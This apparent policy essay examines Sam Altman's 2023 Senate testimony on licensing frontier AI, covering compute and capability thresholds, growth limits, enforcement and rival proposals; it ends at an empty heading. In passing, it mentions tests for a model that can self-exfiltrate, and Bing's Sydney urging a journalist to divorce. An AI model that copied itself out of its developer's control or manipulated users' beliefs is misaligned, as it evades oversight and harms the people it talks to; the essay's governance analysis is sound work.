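# Sam Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony and the proposals to license frontier AI that followed

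## Background: the spring of 2023 and the ways a government can slow or control AI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the United States Senate that a new government agency should license the most capable AI models. In September the two senators who led the subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation with licensing as its first item. Members of Congress have since made further proposals, most recently in 2026. The proposals differ in which models they cover, whether they apply to training a model or to releasing it, and who can refuse permission. Some would also limit how fast AI advances.

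Most of them concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable that exist at the time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, finds that more compute, power and data have consistently produced better models, which is why so many proposals to control AI start from compute.

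### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview to gather user feedback, and built it on a model from a series that had finished training early that year. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the new model scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI had spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behavior before releasing it. In both cases a capable model existed for months before the public could use it, so a rule about training would have applied much earlier than a rule about release.

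Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter also asked policymakers for other measures, including new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power,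 liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It gave no test for deciding whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, which a government would have needed to enforce the moratorium.

The signatories quoted OpenAI in their support. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post about AI systems generally smarter than humans, had said that the "most advanced efforts" might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new ...". The signatories answered, "We agree. That point is now." On 22 May, six days after the Senate hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever returned to the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that one way to coordinate the leading projects would be a collective agreement, backed by a new international organization, that "the rate of growth in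 AI capability at the frontier" be "limited to a certain rate per year". The proposed limit had moved from compute, which anyone with access to the data center can count, to capability, which has no agreed unit. Both posts were tentative and described an agreement among developers, not an act of Congress. The May post also proposed an authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect projects above some threshold of capability or resources and restrict deployment. The three founders wanted no licenses or audits below a "significant capability threshold".

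### What a Senate hearing can and cannot do

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing on 16 May. Blumenthal chaired it, and Hawley was the senior Republican. Altman testified under oath alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Blumenthal introduced the hearing as the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI". He said Congress had faced the same choice over social media and failed to act in time.

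The formal purpose of a congressional hearing is to gather information, according to *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff that serves the committees of both chambers. A committee can hold a hearing before anyone has introduced a bill, and can use what it hears to shape one. It does not have to draft legislation afterwards, base a bill on the testimony, or send a bill to the full Senate. A hearing cannot itself make rules, so for a witness's proposal to become law, a member has to put it into a bill, both chambers have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. The May 2023 hearing could put witnesses on record and show that the senators thought the subject worth their time. Blumenthal also hoped it would prompt companies to act voluntarily, without waiting for Congress.

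Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, told the hearing that Congress was not designed for rapid technological change and that the Senate's founders had meant the chamber to "slow things down, take a harder look at it".

### The instruments

A license is permission that a developer must hold before acting, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law forbids the activity and the license lifts the ban for its holder. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States, for example, sends the Food and Drug Administration its clinical studies, manufacturing details and a draft label, then waits while the agency reviews them. Registration requires a developer to give an authority information, but not to get its permission. People who agree to act for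 a foreign government in the United States must register with the Department of Justice within ten days. They don't need the department to approve the work, but they can go to prison if they willfully fail to register.

A scheme's name does not settle whether it is registration or licensing. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of each one before approving it, and Guha and colleagues give this as a case of registration that works as licensing. Likewise, whether an AI bill creates a licensing scheme depends on whether it lets someone refuse permission.

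*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on public safety risks from frontier models, distinguishes a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop it. Deployment licenses resemble the permissions that governments already require in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The paper argues for also licensing development because thieves can steal a model, or an insider can leak it, before release, and a deployment license does nothing to prevent that. At either stage, the authority could license the activity or the company. Developers also change their models after release, sometimes in ways that alter the risk, so the authority has to decide how large a change requires a new application.

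Pre-release review is testing that a model must undergo, and may have to pass, before the developer offers it to users. If the reviewer can keep a failing model off the market, the review amounts to a license for release. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a design for such a scheme under the term "approval regulation". If the developer only has to run the tests and hand over the results, the duty is much closer to registration. In both cases, somebody has to choose the tests, which is harder for AI than for most products. A crash test imitates real car accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Guha and colleagues doubt that an agency can set good standards for a model without knowing how people will use it.

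A threshold decides which models fall under a license, a registration duty or a review, and a compute threshold sets that line at a fixed amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP (ten septillion operations), and providers of general-purpose models above it must evaluate them for systemic risk, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They do not think it can show how dangerous a model is, and they would have regulators decide on safety measures only after evaluating the model itself. Better methods also let developers get more out of less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss comparable models a few years after it is set.

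A capability threshold applies a rule once a model can do certain listed things, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. This is closer to what people worry about, but it is much harder to administer. Guha and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk, and that further training, better prompts or added software tools can push a model past the threshold after a regulator has approved it. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately forecast its final loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text, partly from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. But it also reported that some capabilities remained hard to predict. A developer can therefore know before a training run that it will cross a compute threshold, but may find out only afterwards that the model has crossed a capability threshold. This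 is a strong reason to use compute in a rule about permission to train.

A growth limit, unlike the instruments described so far, caps how much training compute or capability may rise in a given period. An online proposal titled *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, modeled on the Paris climate agreement's two-degree target, would hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6 times, until 2050. A government could also limit the supply of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a legal limit on the amount of AI computing power that manufacturers may produce each year, and warns that it would raise prices, which would most hurt users who already struggle to afford compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a narrower option, which is to let companies use a model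 for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The research tools would still improve, but with a lag.

A growth limit has to specify whose growth it restricts. If every developer may only double its own compute each year, a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's compute can never catch up while the leader keeps doubling. If the law instead sets a maximum size for any training run and doubles that maximum yearly, the newcomer can grow as fast as it likes until it reaches the maximum. OpenAI's two posts fit the second design better, because they use the phrases "most advanced efforts" and "at the frontier".

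A capability ceiling is a ban on building systems above a stated level, however slowly developers reach it. *Keep the Future Human* proposes such a ban and defines the level by compute, with example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and a separate limit on how fast a model runs. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* defines the level by capability. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

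A pause is a halt to training or release, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The ceiling in the 2025 statement comes close to a pause because it names conditions for lifting the ban, but developers could still train anything short of superintelligence. A pause leaves existing models in use. The economist Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of having a model in the world, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of moving to a stronger and untested one. A pause on training removes only the second danger, and only while the pause lasts. In Gan's model, the extra months make later systems safer only to the extent that safety research uses them to develop better protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

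### Why a license is not a growth limit

Suppose a law requires a license for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked. A developer that has just trained a model with 2×10^25 FLOP, and uses five times as much compute each year, would reach that threshold in one year. It would then need a license for each larger model. If its safety work satisfied the agency each time, it could keep increasing its compute at the same rate, and the threshold would not limit how large its models become.

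If a growth limit replaced the license, training compute could at most double each year. After t years the developer could use up to 2^t times its starting compute. It could reach 10^26 when 2^t equals 5, after about 2.3 years at the earliest.

| Years from the start | License above 10^26 FLOP, fivefold growth | Growth limit, doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 |
| 1 | 1×10^26 | 4×10^25 |
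| 2 | 5×10^26 | 8×10^25 |
| 3 | 2.5×10^27 | 1.6×10^26 |

After three years the licensed developer trains with 125 times its original compute, and the capped one with 8 times. But a developer that stays within the growth limit needs no permission and could release a dangerous model without any test. Adding a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would stop both developers, the licensed one after about 2.4 years and the capped one after about 5.6.

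An agency could slow the industry by refusing licenses, taking a long time to decide on them, or making slow growth a condition of approval. But the agency would have to choose such a policy, or Congress would have to write it into the law, because a bill that only requires licenses doesn't include one.

The fivefold rate is based on Epoch AI's figures, updated on 5 November 2026, which show that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent confidence interval is four to six times a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, the amount the invented developer reaches after two years. The proposal for 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would cut annual growth from a factor of five to a factor of about 1.6.

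### When a review slows progress

Even without a growth limit, a required review can slow AI down, depending on what the developer may do during the review. Suppose a developer releases a new generation of model every 18 months, each trained with ten times the compute of the last. Its training compute grows by 10^(12/18), or about 4.6 times a year, which is within Epoch AI's range. If a law then requires a three-month review of each model, and the developer may not begin training the next one until the review is over, a generation takes 21 months and growth falls to 10^(12/21), or about 3.7 times a year. After three years, training compute would be roughly 52 times the starting level instead of 100.

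If the developer may start the next training run while the reviewers are still at work, the generations stay 18 months apart and growth stays at 4.6. The only effect on speed is that users get each model three months later. Such an overlap would be easy to arrange. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and, on current trends, will reach nine months by around 2027. It sees economic reasons not to run them longer than that. A three-month review fits well within a nine-month run.

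A review's effect on growth also depends on the length of a generation. If a developer achieves fivefold annual growth in two six-month steps, requiring a three-month review between steps would reduce growth to about 2.9 times a year, a much bigger loss than in the 18-month case.

These calculations assume that each new model is still larger than the last by the usual factor, such as ten. A developer that keeps buying chips during the review could exceed that factor. Gan works through a similar case, in which a lab's total compute doubles every six months and the lab begins its research a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path, a year behind, using an eighth of its compute instead of half. In the 18-month example, a developer whose stock of chips kept growing 4.6-fold a year would have enough after 21 months for a model about 15 times the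 size of the last one. Each model would arrive later and be larger, and yearly growth would return to 4.6-fold, unless the law also capped how much larger each model could be than the last.

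## Altman's proposal: an agency that licenses the most capable models

Altman gave the fullest version of the proposal when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman proposed three measures. First, a new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and it could revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. Second, those standards would be based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before its developer could deploy it. His example was a test OpenAI had already used, which checks whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself out of its developer's computers and keep running elsewhere. Third, independent audits would be required,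 in which outside experts say whether a model meets the stated thresholds, including percentage scores on particular questions.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, expected the threat of losing a license to do much to make developers comply, since a developer "could actually be taken out of business", and Altman agreed. But withdrawing a license only works while the developer still controls the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had OpenAI employees among its authors, therefore describes being able to roll back a model at short notice as a prudent practice, and suggests that developers keep weights private until release looks safe so that they can still do this. Altman did not say what withdrawing a license would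 mean for a model whose weights were already public.

Kennedy wanted to see the tests, and Altman promised to send them. In written answers to senators dated 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he enclosed OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's risks and described how the company decided on releases. Sometimes it set a number, such as the share of requests in a risk category that the model must refuse. At other times it judged whether its understanding of a risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. A company can use a standard like that because it answers mainly to itself, but a licensing agency has to tell a rejected applicant which requirement it failed, and Altman's answers gave no list of requirements. He wrote that OpenAI and other leading developers were still working on standardized tests for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the next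 month, also found that the field had no comprehensive set of such tests, and urged governments to invest in them before turning to strict enforcement.

### Licensing, or licensing or registration

Altman's spoken proposal at the hearing was stronger than the one in his prepared text. In his opening statement he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. In the prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for the same two stages. Congress could have followed the prepared text by requiring only registration, which would not have given any official the power to refuse a model. The June answers supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements", which again included that power.

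Altman proposed the new agency only in his spoken answers. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* called his appeal for one the "most headline-grabbing" embrace of regulation by a technology executive. In his written testimony, he instead proposed that the government bring experts and organizations together to write the safety standards and update them regularly. He did not specify there who would grant the licenses.

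| Version | What developers would need | Models covered | Stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Licensing and testing | Above a threshold of capabilities | Development and release | Not named |
| Answer to Kennedy | License, safety tests, outside audits | Above "a certain scale of capabilities" | Tests before deployment; no stage given for the license | New agency |
| Written testimony | Licensing or registration | Above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" | Development and release | Not named |
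| Written answers, June | Registration, disclosure and licensing | Future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe | Risk assessment before deployment | Not named |

The versions also do not make clear what a developer would have to show before training. When Josh Hawley asked about a pause, Altman rejected the idea and said that what mattered was audits, attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Because a model cannot be tested before it exists, the standards would have to apply to the developer's precautions or to evidence from earlier models.

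*Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that a license to develop a model could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training starts. The developer could also train small versions of the model to predict what the full one will do, and test saved copies partway through training. The paper cites US rules for other dangerous work as precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. These rules cover research because the research can hurt people, and the paper applies the same reasoning to AI companies, which often use a model internally, or show it to paid testers, long before they release it.

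Altman said much less about training in his June answers. He suggested requiring license holders to assess risks before deployment, keep their security up to date, and put safeguards on the deployed model. Only the security requirement would clearly apply to a developer during training.

### The nuclear comparisons

Graham compared AI with nuclear power, which he thought could help solve climate change even though the atom bomb had "put a cloud over humanity". He said companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a nuclear plant, and the commission governs how they build it. He asked whether AI tools should need a license too, and Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. Near the end of the hearing, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, made the same comparison and said an AI system should need a license and independent testing. Altman called the comparison "a great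 analogy".

The comparison with nuclear reactors supports a license for training, because a utility needs permission before it builds. It is less useful for deciding who needs a license. A utility and its regulator know in advance that the project is a reactor, but a developer planning a large training run can't be certain whether the model will be able to help someone make a weapon. A thief can also copy a model's weights, whereas a reactor stays where its owner built it.

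Using medicines as the precedent raises a similar problem. *An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, examines approval regulation, in which a company must carry out a required minimum of experiments and the government bases its license partly or wholly on the results. Altman's answer to Kennedy fits that description. The paper gives several reasons to think that such a scheme would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. One is that the product is hard to define, since it has no single use and keeps changing after release.

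Richard Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI built abroad. Altman said the United States should act first, but that an effective system had to be global. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a precedent, although he knew the idea sounded naive. He thought the United States could bring other countries along because the supply chain for AI chips was narrow, few chips were good enough, and the leading companies were subject to American power. When Graham objected that no world organization would succeed without dealing with China, Altman answered that a world organization might not be needed, only some set of controls with global effect.

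This leverage is only over computing power. A country that controls the supply of chips can find out who has enough for a very large training run and can cut buyers off, but it can't learn from this what the finished models can do. Chip controls could therefore help an international body enforce a compute threshold, but not the capability threshold that Altman preferred.

### Which models would need a license

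Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman that any law would need to define what it regulates, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman said a threshold of training compute would be easiest, though he wasn't sure it was the best. The threshold would have to move up or down over time, and more efficient algorithms would be a reason to lower it. He would prefer to list capabilities and license any model that had them, which he called "harder to do, but I think more accurate". When Ossoff asked for examples, he offered a model that can persuade or manipulate people and change their behavior or beliefs, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. He also promised a more considered reply. The June answers still listed how to define the models precisely among the "many open questions".

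The persuasion threshold conflicts with something Altman told another senator. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for the whole technology. Altman replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for later systems, as the field moves toward artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can do. But earlier in the hearing, Gary Marcus had told the senators about research, not yet peer reviewed, in which people's views changed after they used language models with a built-in opinion. If that counts as influencing beliefs, some models already met the threshold in May 2023.

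A workable threshold for persuasion would have to define how much influence is too much, and compared with what. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests treating a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm over what people could do without it. For biological weapons, an agency could in principle compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. For persuasion, it would also have to decide which kinds of influence are harmful, because candidates, advertisers and public health campaigns all try to change what people believe. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into rules is not value-neutral and in some cases not technically feasible, a warning that applies much more strongly to persuasion than to biology.

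The June answers contain another way to draw the line, which is to license future models that are likely to be more capable than any already shown to be safe. This may be more practical than either of the lines Altman gave Ossoff. An appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* develops the idea. If tests show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, weaker models can be presumed to lack them too, and only models expected to be stronger would need permission. Each time a stronger model passes, the line moves up without a new act of Congress. However, someone still has to predict before training whether a new model will be stronger. A model trained with less compute may outperform one trained with more because its developer had better data or a better algorithm, and a regulator might need closely guarded information from the developer to predict this.

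### What later work says about the two triggers

The appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, written three months before President Biden's executive order, also considers a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and estimates that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more. One advantage of such a threshold is that developers can measure compute in advance. Another is that a company that can afford such a run can probably also afford to apply for a license. But the appendix does not recommend relying on compute alone.

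Research since then has found more ways for capable models to stay below such a threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews this work and concentrates on inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A developer can get better results without further training by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it uses much more computation per answer. The second model would be a hundred times below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ansari finds that none of the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice covers inference.

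The example is an illustration, and Ansari doesn't report how large the saving is in practice. The owner also has to pay for the extra computation every time someone uses the model. That expense matters less to someone who needs a single dangerous answer than to a company serving millions of people, so the gap is most serious for the kind of misuse that worried the senators.

Citing Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists other routes that don't depend on inference: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on selected material), reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. A law could count the compute used to train the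 original model together with the compute used to modify it later, but it would still miss models whose combined total stays below the threshold.

Researchers disagree about how useful the compute threshold remains. By Ansari's account, Hooker thinks the relation between compute and risk is too unstable to base a rule on, while Pistillo and colleagues would keep the threshold but add capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues defend the threshold with detailed methods for measuring and updating cumulative training compute, but leave inference as an open problem. Ansari considers training compute a useful first screen but not sufficient on its own. Heim and Koessler argued something similar in 2024, but Ansari has more evidence about what the screen misses.

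Newer work strengthens Guha and colleagues' point that software added after approval can push a model past a capability threshold. Ansari describes how tools, a memory and permission to work in a loop can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. *Frontier AI Regulation* anticipated some of this and suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment of deployed models regularly, for example every three months. A license based on capability would need similar renewals. At each renewal, the agency would judge the model together with the best tools then available, so a developer could lose its license because of software it didn't write.

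Compute and capability work better together as licensing triggers than either does alone. An agency could use compute to decide who needs permission to train a model, and tests of the finished model to decide who may release it. Altman's testimony includes both, but he presented them to Ossoff as alternatives. Even a combined scheme would miss a dangerous model trained below the compute threshold, unless its developer had a separate duty to test it.

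### Whether a government could enforce it

Less than a month after the hearing, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), two computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, published a direct reply titled *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that to stop developers who ignore the law, a government would have to monitor the data centers where training takes place and investigate customers who use a great deal of computing power. As training gets cheaper, the government would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries.

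They support this with figures on cost. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, then one of the most capable language models with public weights, took 384 chips 60 days to train, which they estimate cost under $1 million. At the prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, those 60 days (about 553,000 chip-hours) would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so the estimate holds only near the low end of that range. They concede that licensing only models above a compute threshold might be more feasible, but think it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

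If language models followed the same trend as the image classifiers, which is a guess, a capability that costs $100 million to reach would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. If the saving came from better algorithms rather than cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations, a compute threshold would have to fall from 10^26 FLOP to about 2.3×10^24 to keep covering that capability. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, developers could eventually reach the same capability without a license. By then, the lower threshold would cover many of the startups and researchers Altman wanted to leave out. He had told Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other companies in the lead, and had told Ossoff that a new law must not stop small companies, open-source developers or independent researchers. He did not want to exempt them from everything,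 since a smaller model could still do great harm.

*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges this problem. It suggests lowering the threshold by a formula based on how new models score on standard tests, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. Because others could continue training a model with public weights until it crosses the threshold, the paper suggests minimal requirements for such models, starting one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. Neither idea protects small developers as the threshold falls. The paper also concedes that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to strengthen society's defenses.

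*Frontier AI Regulation* has a better answer for the newest models. It predicts that the most capable models will continue to need very large amounts of compute, even as older capabilities get cheap. If so, only a few developers will be at the frontier at any time, and an agency can find them. Altman similarly told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that having few companies at the leading edge had dangers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer to watch. An agency that examined each new frontier model could discover a dangerous capability while only one or two companies had it. The government could then use the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan allow to prepare, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, as the paper recommends.

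Their objection is therefore strong against any plan to keep a capability out of circulation for good, but much weaker against a requirement to test each new frontier model before release, which is mainly what Altman proposed. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts, and the paper's examples suggest it would be short. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed a language model that outperformed it. After Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them publicly within about a week.

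The surveillance might also be less drastic than Kapoor and Narayanan fear, at least for large training runs. Ansari describes proposals, by Egan and Heim among others, to make cloud companies identify customers who rent computing power for advanced AI, much as banks must identify theirs. Training runs are easier to supervise than inference because they involve a large customer and a long rental, while inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial service, but that none was adequate against a hostile state running its own models. A licensing requirement could thus be enforced much more easily against the American companies Altman had in mind than against the actors Graham was worried about.

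Kapoor and Narayanan also object that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications depend on the same model, one security flaw affects them all, and every employer that uses the model may reject a job applicant it rates badly. They also regard the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture. This complaint is in some tension with their first, because a law that nobody can enforce would not keep competitors out. Both could still be true if honest newcomers gave up while criminals and foreign developers carried on. That would be the worst outcome for Altman's scheme, and his exemption for small developers addresses only the loss of newcomers.

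Stanford HAI doubts that a single new regulator is the right answer because many agencies already have some authority over AI, and another could duplicate or contradict them. It would rather have developers report harmful incidents and submit to outside audits under government oversight, which would inform officials about the risks without requiring a much larger bureaucracy. This would keep the audits, the third measure Altman gave Kennedy, but drop the license. The Brookings reply also argues that licensing is not enough on its own, especially if it covers only models above Altman's threshold. For instance, a lender that uses an ordinary model to reject applicants unfairly would never come before the licensing agency.

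### No limit on speed

None of the versions would limit how fast training compute or capability may grow. Altman thought pace mattered. He told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that OpenAI released its systems while they were still fairly weak to give people and institutions time to understand them, and that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it "all at once" would not go well. But he was describing the company's own practice, and he didn't ask Congress to require it. When Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman first named the risk of slowing American industry so much that China or someone else made faster progress, an objection that a growth limit would also invite.

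The written testimony cites *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI post from February 2023, in a footnote to a promise that OpenAI would be "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of more capable models". The post had raised the possibility of limiting the growth of compute, but the testimony does not mention such a limit.

Altman's June answers don't mention a limit on the growth of frontier capability either, although he and his co-founders had proposed one in *Governance of superintelligence* only a month earlier. Durbin's written question about which guardrails and regulations Altman supported was an obvious place to mention it, but Altman sent him the same passage on registration, disclosure and licensing that he sent Kennedy. Training compute comes up only where he describes OpenAI's internal process, in which a safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to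 be much more capable than earlier ones, often because the company had used far more compute to train them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* briefly lists standards that might suit frontier models in future, including one against large jumps in capability from one model to the next. This is the closest that summer's licensing literature came to a growth limit. A standard could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for better algorithms. If the multiple were three and algorithms had become twice as efficient since that model, the next one could use at most 1.5 times as much compute as that model did.

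Such a rule limits the size of each step, so the speed of growth depends on how often developers can take one. Ignoring improvements in algorithms, suppose the multiple is three and it takes a year to train a model and show that it is safe. Training compute can then triple each year, well below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured. If the same work takes six months, compute can grow ninefold a year and the rule no longer slows anyone down. To limit the growth rate, a legislature would have to add a minimum time between steps. The paper doesn't propose a minimum time or a value for the multiple.

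## What Marcus, Montgomery and the senators proposed instead

Of the three witnesses, only Altman proposed licensing the development of a model as well as its release. Gary Marcus wanted outside scientists to review a system before it reached a mass audience. Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Josh Hawley doubted that agencies work and suggested letting people sue AI companies.

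| Proposal | What brings a system under the rule | When the rule applies | Who can refuse permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | The number of people it will reach | Before and after mass release | A new agency, with outside reviewers |
| Montgomery | Use in a high-risk area, such as credit or hiring | When a company puts the system to that use | Nobody, though Congress might ban some uses |
| Hawley | Harm to a person | After the harm | Nobody, though a court could award damages |

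### A safety review before mass release

When Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, Marcus first proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's. If a company is about to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." He also proposed a "nimble monitoring agency" that would follow products after release and could recall them, and he wanted public funding for research into more trustworthy AI.

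Marcus told Hirono that the developer would write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. It would get a license only after qualified scientists from outside the company judged that it had dealt with the risks. In his written answers of 13 June, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) added that the examiners could demand more data and further safeguards. Small deployments for research would need little more than registration.

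In the same answers he asked for a license for every deployed generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) and watermarks identifying its output. He wanted people to be able to trace harm to the company responsible. Registration would also make that possible, and he gave no grounds on which an official could refuse a license. His proposal would cover far more systems than Altman's scheme, with much lighter obligations for each.

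The safety review depends on the size of the audience. A company that runs a model on its own servers can easily count its users, and many of the harms Marcus described grow with the number of users, including false medical advice, invented accusations and chatbots that quietly shift people's opinions. But a model can also be dangerous before release or with very few users, for example if it helps one person make a pathogen. Altman's proposed tests for dangerous capabilities suit such cases better.

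Marcus's best example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, known inside the company as Sydney. It advised Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, to get a divorce. Marcus told Booker that he would have withdrawn it temporarily, and that he turned from technical writing to policy because Microsoft left it up. Marcus and Rempel Garner noted in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* that similar incidents had occurred months before the public launch. Reviewers with access to Microsoft's test records might therefore have found the problem before the launch, and an agency with recall powers could have withdrawn the chatbot when Microsoft did not.

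Marcus's other example fits the review less well. OpenAI had introduced plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, and within weeks someone built Auto-GPT, open-source software that lets a language model use the internet and work with source code. Marcus said it frightened him and that an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. But OpenAI did not make Auto-GPT, and no company was preparing to launch it to 100 million people. To catch it before its release, the agency would have needed OpenAI to assess what other people might build with its plugins, which is much harder than testing a finished product.

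Durbin asked which existing agency could oversee AI. Marcus replied that several, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could handle parts of the job, but that the number of risks and the expertise required called for a cabinet-level organization. He also wanted an international agency. When Durbin asked how it would get authority over everyone, Marcus said the question was probably above his pay grade. In his opening statement, he had also suggested a global research body for AI safety modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. This would be quite different from an international agency with authority over companies, since a laboratory can study models without having power over the companies that make them.

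He thought the companies would support global coordination because, without it, they might have to train some 190 models, one for each country's rules. This probably overstates the compute required, since a company could train one model and fine-tune it for each country. Even if each round of fine-tuning took 1 percent of the original training compute, all 190 rounds together would take less than twice that original amount. The companies would still have to satisfy 190 regulators, which may be the better reason for them to want a common standard.

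### Rules for particular uses

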